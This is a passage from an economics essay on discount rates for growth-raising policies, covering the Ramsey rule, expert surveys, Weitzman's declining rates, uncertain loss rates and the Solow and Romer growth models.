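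- Pure time preference multiplies this later gain by exp(−δt).

The loss equals the gain when exp(rt) × exp(−ηgt) × exp(−δt) = 1, which means that r = δ + ηg.

With δ = 0, η = 2 and g = 2%, the discount rate is 4%. Consumption doubles in about 35 years, and an extra dollar is then worth a quarter of what it is worth today. After a century people consume 7.4 times as much, and an extra dollar is worth one fifty-fifth as much. The 4% comes entirely from the recipients being richer, since nobody counts for less because they were born later and every dollar arrives. If growth stopped, the rate would drop to zero, and if people became poorer, it would be negative. A loss rate of 2% would stay the same in either case because it doesn't depend on how rich the recipients are.

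The rate depends on time only because people usually get richer as time passes. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, argues that over the long horizons of climate policy, time is at best a poor proxy for growth and its effect on the value of consumption. Cowen has a similar complaint, and would replace ηg with rough, direct comparisons of how well off people are. Anyone who thinks a dollar matters less to the rich can give it less weight when it goes to them, without using a discount rate. This also works when growth fails. Someone judging how bad a future collapse of civilisation would be can't assume that incomes keep rising.

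### What δ and η stand for, and which values economists defend

The dispute over η is about how much more a dollar matters to someone poorer, whereas the dispute over δ is about whether lateness matters in itself. If one person consumes twice as much as another, a dollar for the poorer person is worth 2^η dollars for the richer one, which is about 1.4 dollars at η = 0.5, 2 at η = 1, 4 at η = 2 and 16 at η = 4. In the Ramsey rule, η applies to richer later generations just as it would to rich people today. So an economist who chooses a high η to argue against sacrifices for a richer future also has a strong reason to favour redistribution from rich to poor today.

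In *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, Dietz and Hepburn (2013) note that η represents attitudes to unequal consumption over time, to inequality between people, and to risk, all at once. There is no obvious reason why one number should fit all three, which is partly why estimates vary so much. They cite a study of reported happiness that puts η just above 1. Stern's review of climate economics used 1, and several of its critics preferred a value between 2 and 4. Dietz and Hepburn think very few economists would defend a central estimate much below 0.5.

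In 2014, for the paper *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues contacted 627 people who had written about discounting in leading economics journals. Of these, 185 gave numerical answers to questions about global averages over more than a hundred years.

| | Median | Mean | Most common | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 | 0 to 8% |
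| Eta (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per person (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2% | −2% to 5% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 2% | 0 to 10% |

Zero was the most common answer for δ, and 38% of respondents chose 0.1% or less. But half chose 0.5% or higher, so Drupp and colleagues rejected the claim that experts broadly agree on a rate near zero.

Most of these experts didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each person's own δ, η and g into the formula, the average result was 3.5%, about 1.2 percentage points above the average rate they recommended. Many wrote comments explaining what the formula leaves out. Those who mentioned uncertainty recommended rates 0.7 points lower than those who did not. In theory, uncertainty about growth should lower the rate. Respondents were recommending a rate for benefits already adjusted for their own risk,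 so doubt about whether a particular project works should not have affected their answers.

### Fixed sums and proportional gains

The Ramsey rule gives the right rate for a fixed sum, such as $100 for someone living a century from now. A growth policy instead raises that person's consumption by a percentage, which in our running example is 10.5% whether people are then seven times as rich as today or no richer.

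This changes the rate. The number of dollars in a 1% gain grows at g, along with consumption, while the value of each dollar falls at δ + ηg. The value of the gain therefore falls at

δ + ηg − g = δ + (η − 1)g.

At η = 1 the two effects of growth cancel, because someone twice as rich gets twice as many dollars from a 1% gain, and each dollar is worth half as much to them. The table shows the rates for δ = 0 and g = 2%, with the weight after a century in brackets.

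| η | Rate on a fixed sum | Rate on a proportional gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% (0.37) | −1% (2.7) |
| 1 | 2% (0.14) | 0% (1) |
| 1.5 | 3% (0.050) | 1% (0.37) |
| 2 | 4% (0.018) | 2% (0.14) |

The median survey answers are δ = 0.5% and η = 1, which give a discount rate of 0.5% on a proportional gain, whatever the growth rate. The mean answers give 1.7%, half the 3.4% that the Ramsey rule gives for a fixed sum.

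If each year there is also a chance λ that the whole gain disappears, the discount rate on the expected gain becomes δ + (η − 1)g + λ. For someone with δ = 0 and η = 1, only doubt reduces the value of later gains. This person would still discount the electricity from a dam at 2% a year if the dam produced the same amount every year and the electricity's dollar value didn't rise with incomes. At η = 2, rising wealth reduces the value of a proportional gain by 2% a year, even if the policy is certain to work. Raising η from 1 to 2 therefore matters about as much as adding a 2% yearly risk of losing the whole gain.

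An analyst can easily count the wealth effect twice by writing the gain as a percentage of today's consumption, forgetting that the percentage will apply to a larger base, and then discounting at the full Ramsey rate. With η = 1, g = 2% and λ = 2%, this error gives our running example about a quarter of its correct value. The analyst should either convert the gain into future dollars before using the Ramsey rate, or keep it as a percentage and use the lower rate.

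### The small-change assumption

The derivation used marginal utility, the value of one extra dollar to someone whose consumption is already fixed at c₀ × exp(gt), so the rule takes that growth path as given. This is reasonable when evaluating a bridge but awkward when evaluating a policy meant to change the path.

Cowen uses the distinction between marginal and inframarginal changes to explain the problem. A marginal change is small enough that people still value the next unit about the same, so market prices can measure it. An inframarginal change is large enough to alter how much they value it. Water costs more in a desert country than in one with many lakes, because an extra litre is worth more there. But either country would collapse if it lost all its water, and we can't learn from the price of a litre which collapse would be worse. Cowen thinks a higher growth rate is an inframarginal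 change, because people a century later will be much wealthier than they would otherwise have been. Prices and interest rates can't measure a difference that large, so he prefers rough comparisons of well-being.

Dietz and Hepburn keep the utility function and ask how large the error is in conventional cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies each year's gain by marginal utility. This is accurate only if the gain is small. With logarithmic utility, raising consumption by a proportion x adds ln(1 + x) to utility, but the conventional method counts it as x. For a 10% gain, the conventional method gives 0.1 instead of 0.095, an overestimate of about 5%.

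This is close to the error for our running example after a hundred years. If growth rises by a full percentage point, consumption after a century is 172% higher than it would have been, so the conventional method counts a gain of 1.72 when the true gain in utility is 1. Setting the discount rate from the new growth path gives only 0.63, because it values every extra dollar as if people already had all the others.

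We can avoid this error by comparing utility over the whole path with and without the policy. Dietz and Hepburn did this for a plan to keep carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 420 parts per million, using DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate. They expressed the benefit as the one-off rise in present consumption that would add as much well-being as the plan. With δ = 1% and η = 0.5, the conventional method undervalued the plan by about $25 trillion, or 30%. When the rise in present consumption is very large, each extra dollar adds noticeably less well-being, so it takes more dollars to match the plan's benefits than the conventional method implies. At η = 1, the plan failed the conventional test on two of the three growth paths they tried, even though it raised total well-being. The true benefit in those cases was close to zero, and they warn against putting much trust in the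 sign of such a small result.

Their other example was the Nam Theun II dam in Laos, which cost roughly 10% of national consumption in a peak year of construction. For values of η between 3 and 3.75, the conventional method could get the sign wrong. They took the dam's costs and benefits from the World Bank's appraisal, which counted its effect on the level of income but left out any effect on long-run growth. If a project's level effect alone can be too large for the conventional method, a permanent growth effect will eventually be too large as well, however small it is at first.

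These calculations weaken Cowen's case for abandoning formal cost-benefit analysis, but not his objection to using market prices for large changes. An economist can value a large change by comparing whole paths, but must then choose a utility function for people far richer than anyone alive, about whom there is no evidence. That choice matters little for a boost of 0.1 points over one century.

### How likely must the policy be to work?

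We can now value the running example by comparing whole paths, assuming the policy works with probability p and the whole gain has a chance λ of disappearing each year.

As before, the boost adds Δt to logarithmic utility in year t, whatever the baseline growth rate, and the gain survives that long with probability exp(−λt). Multiplying by p and by exp(−δt), for pure time preference, and adding up all future years gives

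total expected gain = pΔ × ∫ t exp(−(δ + λ)t) dt = pΔ/(δ + λ)².

If δ = 0 and λ = 2%, the total is p × 0.001/0.0004, or 2.5p. Giving up 1% of one year's consumption lowers utility by −ln(0.99), or 0.01005, so the policy is worthwhile if p is more than 0.01005/2.5, or 0.4%. About 41% of the total comes from years after the first century, so the result does not depend mainly on people in the very remote future.

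The next table keeps δ at zero and varies the loss rate.

| Loss rate (λ) | Average years until the gain disappears | Total utility gain if the policy works | Lowest p that justifies the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 40 | 0.025% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 50 | 2.5 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |

Because the formula squares δ + λ, doubling this sum quadruples the chance of success a policy needs to be worth its cost. A policy with a 2% chance of working is worth its cost if δ + λ is below about 4.5%.

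Only the sum of δ and λ matters, so a 2% loss rate and a 2% rate of pure time preference lead to the same verdict. But evidence that reforms usually last for centuries would change the verdict only for someone who discounts because the gain might be lost.

For this policy, the conventional method gives 2.63p (the 2.6 years' worth of consumption found earlier) instead of 2.5p, so the small-change assumption causes little error. For a boost of a full percentage point, it gives 50p, while comparing whole paths gives 25p. If λ is also reduced to 1%, the conventional sum grows without limit, while the true total is 100p.

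The 0.4% threshold is low mainly because the policy is so cheap. For the ten-year sacrifice of a fifth of consumption, the loss of utility is about 2.23, so p must exceed 89%. The threshold also depends on several other assumptions:

- **The value of η.** With η = 2 and g = 2%, the threshold rises from 0.4% to about 1.7%, because people are richer when most of the gains arrive.
- **What a failed policy does.** The formula gives failure a value of zero. If the policy has a chance q of lowering growth by the same 0.1 points, and a mistake lasts as long as a success, the total depends on p − q. Then p has to exceed q by 0.4 percentage points.
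- **What happens to past gains.** If the boost ends but people keep what they have gained, the total is pΔ/[δ(δ + λ)]. With δ = 0.5% and λ = 2%, this is 8p, compared with 1.6p if everything disappears.
- **The number of people.** The formula treats the population as constant. If it grows by 0.5% a year and we add up everyone's well-being, as Dietz and Hepburn do, we subtract 0.5% from δ + λ. The threshold then falls to 0.23%.

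The calculation also depends on the policy having a growth effect. If the policy had only a level effect of 0.1%, the total gain would be p × ln(1.001)/(δ + λ), or 0.05p when δ = 0 and λ = 2%, and the threshold would rise from 0.4% to 20%. The growth effect is worth fifty times as much because it adds another 0.1% every year, and the gain lasts fifty years on average.

That comparison understates level effects, because a policy that only changes the level of income may still speed up growth for a while. If the boost of 0.1 points is certain to stop after ten years, it leaves consumption about 1% higher. With the same 2% yearly chance of losing everything, the total is 0.45p and the threshold is 2.2%.

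### Uncertain growth lowers the rate

The Ramsey rule as stated so far assumes we know how fast the economy will grow. If growth is uncertain, the discount rate should be lower, because an extra dollar is especially valuable if people turn out to be poor.

If next year's consumption is equally likely to be 10% higher or 10% lower than today's, and η = 2, an extra dollar next year will be worth 0.83 times as much as one today if consumption rises (1/1.1²) and 1.23 times as much if it falls (1/0.9²). The average is 1.03, so a dollar that is certain to arrive is worth 3% more than it would be if consumption were certain to stay the same. This is because a fall in consumption raises the value of a dollar by more than an equal rise lowers it.

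To extend this to many years, economists usually treat each year's growth as an independent draw from a normal distribution. If log consumption grows by μ a year on average, with standard deviation σ, the rule becomes

r = δ + ημ − ½η²σ².

This is the extended Ramsey rule, and the amount by which uncertainty lowers the rate is the precautionary effect. Some economists write the rule with the growth rate of average consumption, g = μ + ½σ², instead of average log growth. The last term is then −½η(η + 1)σ². The rate is the same, but the wealth effect and the precautionary effect are both larger.

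Gollier (2011), in *On the Underestimation of the Precautionary Effect in Discounting*, used this version with η = 2 and δ = 0 to calculate discount rates for 190 countries from their growth in income per person between 1969 and 2010. In the United States, growth averaged 1.74% with a standard deviation of 2.11%. The wealth effect adds 3.48 percentage points and the precautionary effect subtracts only 0.13, giving a rate of 3.35%. The precautionary effect is also around 0.1 points in France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

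Across all 190 countries, the average precautionary effect is 1 point, which lowers the average rate from 3.54% to 2.54%. The effect is largest in Liberia, at about 11.5 points, because the standard deviation there was almost 20%. But Liberia adds only 0.06 points to the average, so most of it must come from unstable growth in many other countries. Gollier concludes that rates based on rich countries are too high for a global problem like climate change, since much of the damage will fall on people with less secure incomes. The effect depends heavily on η, and would be only a third as large at η = 1, the median in the expert survey.

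Uncertainty about growth raises the present value of a future benefit, while doubt about a policy lowers it. In a country with the average figures from Gollier's 190, a benefit of one dollar in fifty years would be worth 17 cents today if growth were certain. Allowing for uncertain growth raises the value to 28 cents, because people might be poor and need the dollar badly. If there is also a 2% yearly chance that the benefit disappears, its value falls to 10 cents. Uncertainty about growth affects how much people can be expected to need the benefit, while doubt about the policy affects how likely they are to get it. Someone who lowers the discount rate because "the future is uncertain" has allowed only for uncertain growth, and would overvalue a policy that may not work.

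Nor does the precautionary effect help a growth policy as much as it helps a project that pays a fixed sum. A proportional gain is smallest in dollars when people are poorest, so it provides little insurance against a bad future. The rate on such a gain is the extended rule with η − 1 in place of η:

δ + (η − 1)μ − ½(η − 1)²σ².

At η = 2 the precautionary term is a quarter as large as it is for a fixed sum. At η = 1 it disappears, so the break-even threshold of 0.4% is the same however much growth fluctuates, provided the fluctuations do not affect the policy's chance of working or of losing its gains.

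The precautionary effect is much larger when good or bad luck persists. Gollier also treated each country's growth over the whole 41 years as a single draw from one worldwide distribution. Growth differed so much between countries that the precautionary effect rose to 3.8 points, against a wealth effect of 4.5, leaving a rate of only 0.7%. This calculation gives Samoa as much weight as China, and weighting countries by population raises the rate to 1.6%. It also implausibly assumes that the United States and Liberia have the same growth prospects over the next forty years. But it shows why the duration of shocks matters. Independent yearly shocks partly cancel out and lower the rate equally at every horizon, while lasting uncertainty about the growth trend does not cancel out and lowers the rate more at longer horizons.

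## How does it compare with Weitzman's declining discount rates?

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, made the most influential argument for lower discount rates at longer horizons. He showed that someone unsure which discount rate is right should discount the very distant future at close to the lowest rate that might be right. This uncertainty makes the distant future count for more, while doubt about growth policies makes it count for less. Both effects come from averaging over possibilities, and Weitzman's averaging also applies to a policy's loss rate.

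### Averaging discount factors

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value a distant benefit when nobody knows what return capital will earn by then. A technology we can't imagine today may make investment extraordinarily productive, or progress may be disappointing.

Suppose the right discount rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability, and will never change. At the average rate of 3%, a dollar a century away is worth 5 cents today. But the dollar is worth 37 cents at 1% and 0.7 cents at 5%, which average 19 cents. We want the dollar's expected present value, so we should average the discount factors, not the rates.

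A constant rate of 1.7% would also make the dollar worth 19 cents. This is the certainty-equivalent rate over the whole century, the single rate that gives the same discount factor as averaging the factors for each possible rate. It covers the early decades, when the 5% rate still had a large influence. By year 100 the averaged factor is falling by only 1.07% a year, which is the rate for comparing a benefit in year 100 with one in year 101.

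| Year | Factor at a constant 3% | Average of the 1% and 5% factors | Certainty-equivalent rate up to that year | Rate in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.19 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.068 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.0000003 | 0.0034 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The rate in year t is a weighted average of the possible rates. If rate rⱼ has probability pⱼ, its weight is proportional to pⱼ × exp(−rⱼt), the probability times the discount factor. In our example, the 1% and 5% rates start with equal weight, but by year 100 the 1% rate has 98% of the weight because the discount factor at 5% has become so much smaller. Weitzman proved that the weight on every rate above the lowest shrinks to zero, and that the average rate falls each year by the weighted variance of the possible rates. Here the decline is 0.04 percentage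 points a year at first and almost zero after two centuries.

A declining rate does not cancel the discounting that comes before it. If everyone knew that the rate would be 3% for the next fifty years and uncertain only after that, every benefit beyond year 50 would first shrink to 22% of its value. Only comparisons between dates after year 50 would use the lower rates.

The argument also works only if the differences between the possible rates last. If returns always drifted back to a known average, a high or low rate would eventually stop mattering. Weitzman answers that we have to estimate the average too, and that doubt about the estimate does not go away. He also assumes that the investment is small and that its payoff is unrelated to how well the economy does. A growth policy violates the second assumption, because the dollar value of a proportional gain is larger in a richer economy.

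### The gamma formula and the survey of economists

In a later article, *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman replaced the handful of possible rates with the opinions of 2,160 economists. He asked them which single real interest rate they would use for projects to reduce climate change. Their answers averaged just under 4%, with a standard deviation of just under 3%, and the most common answer was 2%.

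The answers roughly fit a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero, rises to a peak and has a long tail of high values. Averaging discount factors over this distribution gives a simple result:

r(t) = a/(b + t),

where a is the mean squared divided by the variance, and b is the mean divided by the variance. The rate starts at the mean, a/b, has halved by year b, and approaches zero. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, fit Weitzman's data with a = 1.78 and b = 45.1, which gives the following schedule.

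| Year | Rate in that year | Discount factor | Factor at a constant 3.95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.5% | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.019 |
| 200 | 0.7% | 0.049 | 0.0004 |
| 500 | 0.3% | 0.012 | 0.000000003 |

Each economist in this exercise believes in a constant discount rate, and the decline comes entirely from the differences between their rates. But economists may differ because they are unsure of a fact, such as the future return on capital, or because they hold different values, and averaging isn't obviously right in both cases.

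If economists are all estimating the same fact, adding more estimates should make the combined estimate more precise. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom argue that the formula should then use the standard error of the mean, which shrinks as the sample grows, instead of the standard deviation. With 2,160 independent estimates, the rate would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points over a century. But economists read the same studies and use the same data, so their estimates are hardly independent, and the right decline is probably somewhere between this figure and the one the standard deviation gives.

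If the economists hold different values, averaging their discount factors combines their preferences rather than accounting for uncertainty. The most patient economists then have the most influence on how much the distant future counts, because the others give it almost no weight.

Dong and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They estimated δ and η for 79,273 people in 76 countries from survey questions about private choices, and scaled the results to match the expert survey by Drupp and colleagues. For each person they calculated the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from one extra tonne of emissions. Average preferences gave a figure of $5.40 per tonne of carbon, but the average of everyone's own figures was $30.50, 5.6 times as much. They call the difference the Weitzman premium. Under other assumptions the ratio ranged from 2.7 to 195.

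The median person's figure was $7, and about 77% of people had a figure below the average. A carbon price of $30.50 would therefore be too high by most people's own preferences. Using the average may still be a good way to settle a disagreement about values, but it needs a defence based on fairness or democracy, which Weitzman's argument about uncertainty doesn't provide.

Disagreement about how long a growth policy's effects last is mostly about facts. Freeman and Groom's argument therefore implies that an analyst should average over the uncertainty that remains after combining the evidence, rather than over every opinion in the profession.

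### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

Christian Gollier, of the Toulouse School of Economics, noticed that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite answer. Suppose a project costs $1 today and pays $20 in a hundred years, and the market rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%.

- The present-value test converts the payoff into today's money. On average, $20 in a century is worth 20 × 0.187, or $3.75, so the project passes easily.
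- The future-value test asks what the dollar would have earned in the market instead. It would have grown to $2.72 at 1% or $148.41 at 5%, which averages $75.57. The project pays only $20, so it fails.

As the time horizon lengthens, the discount rate falls towards the lowest possible rate under the present-value test and rises towards the highest under the future-value test. Over a century, the present-value test gives a rate of 1.7% and the future-value test gives 4.3%.

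Economists disagreed at first about what had gone wrong. Gollier initially thought that both tests were wrong, while Cameron Hepburn and Ben Groom thought that both were right. Freeman (2009), in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, sided with Weitzman and proved that the future-value test can reject projects that raise expected utility. The test adds up dollars from different futures as if they were worth the same, but in Freeman's model interest rates are high when future consumption is high, so market investments return the most in futures where people need extra money least.

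When people save sensibly, a dollar in year t is worth exp(−rt) of today's dollars to them, whatever r turns out to be. In our example, the $148.41 that the market pays at 5% is therefore worth $1 today, and so is the $2.72 it pays at 1%. The project's $20 is worth $7.36 today if the rate is 1% and 13 cents if it is 5%, or $3.75 on average, so the project is better than the market even though the market pays more dollars on average.

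*How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2009) shows that the two tests agree once each possible future is weighted by how much people in it value an extra dollar. In the future-value test, the weight on the 5% future drops from 50% to 1.8%, and the required payoff drops from $75.57 to $5.34, the same as in the present-value test. Both tests then imply a discount rate that declines towards the lowest possible rate.

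The example is exact only for logarithmic utility, where people consume the same amount today whatever the interest rate. If η is above 1, a high return leads people to consume more today, which makes an extra dollar today less valuable in that case and shifts weight towards the low rate. Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate?*, proved that Weitzman's formula gives a rate that is too high when η is above 1 and too low when it is below 1.

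These results assume a single permanent change in the return on capital. When Gollier instead let the return vary independently from year to year, the discount rate was the same at every horizon. Britain, France and Norway use Weitzman's present-value rule for long-term policies, but Gollier found in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that no social preference within standard expected-utility theory supports it in general. The right rate depends on how future interest rates and future consumption move together, which can't be determined from a list of possible interest rates.

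### When uncertain growth makes the rate decline

We can avoid this problem by starting from consumption and using the Ramsey rule. Suppose δ = 0 and η = 2, and that trend growth is permanently either 1% or 3%, with equal probability. If growth were certain to be 2%, the average of the two, the discount rate would be 4%. After a century, people will be 2.7 times as rich if the trend is 1% and 20 times as rich if it is 3%. An extra dollar then will be worth 13.5 cents today in the first case and 0.25 cents in the second. The average is 6.9 cents, which corresponds to a discount rate of 2.7% a year over the century. The year-to-year rate falls to 2.1% by year 100, close to the 2% that would apply if growth were certain to be 1%.

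Now suppose growth is still equally likely to be 1% or 3%, but is drawn independently each year. The discount rate is then 3.98% at every horizon. The yearly odds are the same in both examples, but the rate declines only when the difference in growth persists.

How much it declines depends on what lasts. Gollier (2008), in *Discounting with fat-tailed economic growth*, worked through several possibilities:

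- **Shocks that fade within a few years.** If 30% of one year's unusual growth carries over into the next, the precautionary effect eventually doubles. It starts at only about a quarter of a point when η = 2, and the doubling is nearly complete within years, so this does little to justify lower rates for later centuries.
- **Long booms and occasional slumps.** One statistical model of the United States between 1890 and 1994 has normal periods with growth of 2.25% a year and rare slumps in which consumption falls by 6.78% a year. Starting from a normal period, the rate declines from 4.3% to 3.4% over a century. Starting from a slump it rises, because people expect a recovery.
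- **Unknown volatility.** Suppose there is a 1 in 19 chance that the variance of growth is really ten times its historical average, and otherwise it is half that average. The rate then falls from 3.3% to 1.0%, although only over a very long time.

Weitzman (2012), in *The Ramsey Discounting Formula for a Hidden-State Stochastic Growth Process*, combined two further kinds of lasting uncertainty. We don't know the current growth trend, because yearly fluctuations hide it, and the trend itself may drift. The average rate up to year t is

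r(t) = δ + ημ − ½η²(σ² + s²t + w²t²/3).

Here μ is the best estimate of trend growth, σ is the size of the yearly fluctuations, s is the uncertainty about today's trend, and w is the typical yearly drift. The fluctuations lower the rate equally at every horizon. As the horizon lengthens, s makes the rate fall in a straight line, and w makes it fall faster and faster.

Weitzman set δ = 0, η = 2, μ = 2% and σ = 3%. He chose a drift of just 0.08 percentage points a year, so small that it would have only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a century without growth. The rate still falls from 3.8% today to 2.9% after a century and 1.2% after two. Of the 0.9 points lost in the first century, about half come from not knowing today's trend and half from the drift. After about 250 years the formula gives a negative rate. (Weitzman's own figure for that year, 0.4%, is slightly too high.)

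Weitzman didn't take the negative rates literally. They arise because the model allows growth to be disastrously low for centuries, which would make a dollar extremely valuable to people living then. He called putting numbers into the formula an act of hubris, and presented the results as a sign that very low rates are hard to rule out. The slower decline over the first century seems more credible because it doesn't depend on such remote possibilities.

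### Why this does little for a growth policy

All the rates in the last few paragraphs apply to a fixed sum that is certain to arrive. A growth policy instead gives a proportional gain, which is smaller in dollars when people are poor.

Economists describe the difference with a benefit's beta, the percentage by which it rises when consumption is 1% higher. A fixed sum has a beta of 0 and a proportional gain has a beta of 1. In *Discounting and Growth*, Gollier points out that a positive beta adds a risk premium to the discount rate, because the benefit is largest when people need it least. If shocks to growth persist, consumption becomes more uncertain with each extra year, so the risk premium rises with the horizon while the rate on a fixed sum falls. The total discount rate declines with the horizon only if beta is less than half of η. For a proportional gain, the discount rate on its expected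 dollar value is therefore constant if η = 2 and rises with the horizon if η = 1.

The expected dollar gain from growth policies rises along with that discount rate, so the higher rate need not make them worth less than we thought. With η = 1, δ = 0 and trend growth again equally likely to be 1% or 3%, a 1% gain in consumption a century from now equals 2.7% of today's average consumption if growth is slow and 20.1% if it is fast, an average of 11.4%. The right discount rate for that average is 2.43%, compared with 1.57% for a fixed sum. At 2.43%, the 11.4% is worth exactly 1% of today's consumption.

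This agrees with the earlier result that, at η = 1, the value of a proportional gain does not depend on baseline growth or uncertainty about it. Gollier (2016), in *Evaluation of long-dated assets*, proves more generally that, with average growth held fixed, uncertainty about the growth process never lowers the present value of a long-term benefit and has no effect when beta equals η.

At η = 2, uncertain growth raises the value of a growth policy only moderately. Compared with growth of exactly 2%, it multiplies the value of a proportional gain a century from now by 1.5, and that of a fixed sum by 3.8.

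Overlooking the risk premium can cause a large error. Suppose an analyst correctly forecasts that a 1% gain will be worth an average of 11.4% of today's consumption, then discounts it at the declining rate for fixed sums. With η = 1, the result is 2.4%, more than twice the true value. It is too high because the chance that people will be rich raises the forecast, while the chance that they will be poor lowers the discount rate.

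All this assumes that the policy raises consumption by the same percentage in every future. A research programme might instead raise it by a larger percentage in a thriving economy, which can use the discoveries, or in a stagnant one, which has few other sources of progress. The programme's beta would then differ from 1, and uncertainty about baseline growth would affect its value even at η = 1.

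### Averaging over loss rates

Weitzman's argument about interest rates and growth therefore doesn't change the value of a growth policy for someone with δ = 0 and η = 1. But the loss rate λ, the yearly chance that the whole gain disappears, is also uncertain, and we can average over its possible values as Weitzman averaged over interest rates.

Suppose λ is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%, so that gains last an average of 20 or 1,000 years, respectively. The average loss rate is 2.55%. The table shows the chance that the gain survives at each rate, and the loss rate implied by the average of those two chances.

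| Year | Survival if λ = 5% | Survival if λ = 0.1% | Average chance of survival | Implied loss rate in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.55% |
| 10 | 61% | 99% | 80% | 1.96% |
| 50 | 8% | 95% | 52% | 0.49% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 90% | 46% | 0.14% |
| 200 | 0.005% | 82% | 41% | 0.10% |

The gain has a 46% chance of lasting a century, compared with 8% if λ were certain to be 2.55%. The implied discount rate falls over time, although no policy becomes safer with age. A fragile gain will almost certainly have disappeared by year 100, so a gain that remains then has a 99% chance of being durable. Uncertainty about how fast gains vanish therefore implies a higher discount rate for the near future than for the far future.

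The chance that a policy never works is an extreme case of the same thing. A 2% chance of working is like a 98% chance that the gain disappears immediately and a 2% chance that it lasts forever, so all of the discounting happens at the start.

No version of the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle arises here. An interest rate is what a dollar could earn elsewhere, so we can use it to carry a project's costs forward or its benefits back. A loss rate only determines how likely the gain is to survive, and the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances under each possible loss rate.

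Averaging over the two loss rates greatly increases the value of our running example, the policy that adds 0.1 percentage points to growth. If the policy works, its total gain in utility is Δ/λ², which is 0.4 when λ is 5% and 1,000 when λ is 0.1%. The average is about 500. If the loss rate were known to be 2.55%, the mean of the two, the total would be only 1.5. Sacrificing a fifth of consumption for ten years reduces utility by 2.23 units, so at a known rate of 2.55% it would not be worthwhile even if the policy were sure to work. When the two loss rates are equally likely, the sacrifice is worthwhile if the policy has at least a 0.45% chance of working.

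Nearly all of that value depends on the possibility that gains last a thousand years, and about three quarters of it arrives after the year 3000. Equal odds may greatly overstate the probability of such lasting gains. But if we reduce it to 1%, the total is still about 10, and 96% of that comes from the thousand-year case. The sacrifice then needs a 21% chance of working. A small amount of pure time preference matters more. With equal odds, setting δ at 0.5% lowers the total from 500 to 14.

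A gamma distribution gives even stranger results. If λ has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2%, the chance that the gain survives to year t is 50/(50 + t). If it survives, the boost has added Δt to utility by then, so the expected gain rises towards 50Δ, or 0.05, and never fades. The gain is certain to disappear eventually, yet its expected effect on well-being approaches that of a permanent rise of about 5% in income. Its total expected value is infinite, as it is whenever the standard deviation of λ is at least 71% of the mean.

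This happens because the gamma distribution includes loss rates arbitrarily close to zero, which we have good reason to exclude. Stern's allowance of 0.1% a year for human extinction would alone limit the total to 1,000. But the result depends heavily on the minimum rate we choose, since halving it would quadruple the limit.

It is hard to tell from short studies how long effects last, and this matters most when the loss rate is low. Over thirty years, 97% of gains survive if λ is 0.1% and 86% if it is 0.5%, but the running example is worth 25 times as much at the lower rate.

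## Can any policy raise the growth rate permanently?

Our running example assumes a policy that permanently raises the growth rate by 0.1 percentage points. Whether any policy can do that depends on what causes growth, and economists have three main families of theory. In the Solow model, more saving raises the level of income but not the long-run growth rate. In models where ideas give increasing returns, more research raises the growth rate permanently. In semi-endogenous models, more research raises growth for decades, but growth then returns to a rate that depends on how fast the number of researchers is rising.

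### The Solow model

In Robert Solow's 1956 model, output Y depends on capital K (machines and buildings), the number of workers L, and technology A, which makes each worker more productive:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α).

The exponent α, here taken to be 1/3, measures how much output responds to capital. Each year, people save and invest a share s of output, and a share d of capital wears out, so capital grows by sY − dK.

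Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, but it wears out just as fast. If people start to save more, capital therefore grows faster only until replacing worn-out machines and equipping new workers uses up the extra saving. In the long run, output per worker is

A × [s/(n + g + d)]^(α/(1−α)),

where n is population growth and g is the growth rate of technology. Saving affects the level of this path, but the path rises at g, which comes from outside the model.

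With α = 1/3, raising the saving share from 20% to 22% eventually raises output per worker by 4.9%. Consumption rises by only 2.3%, because people now save more of what they earn. If n is 1%, g is 2% and d is 5%, half of the rise in output takes about 13 years.

Cowen compares a Solow economy to a lobster that loses an arm and grows another. When a disaster destroys capital, the return on the remaining capital goes up, people save more, and the economy moves back towards its old path. The very quick recovery of some countries from wars may be an example. In this model, only a change in the rate of technological progress would alter growth permanently, so science policy matters far more than saving.

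### Ideas and increasing returns

From the mid-1980s, economists built models in which policy can change long-run growth. The simplest kind counts skills and knowledge as capital and assumes this broader capital has no diminishing returns. Output is then Y = AK, with A now a constant, and the growth rate is sA − d. If the capital stock is worth three years of output, A is 1/3, and the same two-point rise in saving permanently raises annual growth by 0.67 percentage points.

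Paul Romer's 1990 model and its successors explain growth by ideas instead. A computer makes one worker more productive, but any number of workers can use the same spreadsheet program. A firm can double its output by building a second identical factory, without having to invent its product again. If knowledge doubles too, output more than doubles, which is what economists mean by increasing returns. The central equation is

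growth rate of knowledge = θ × R,

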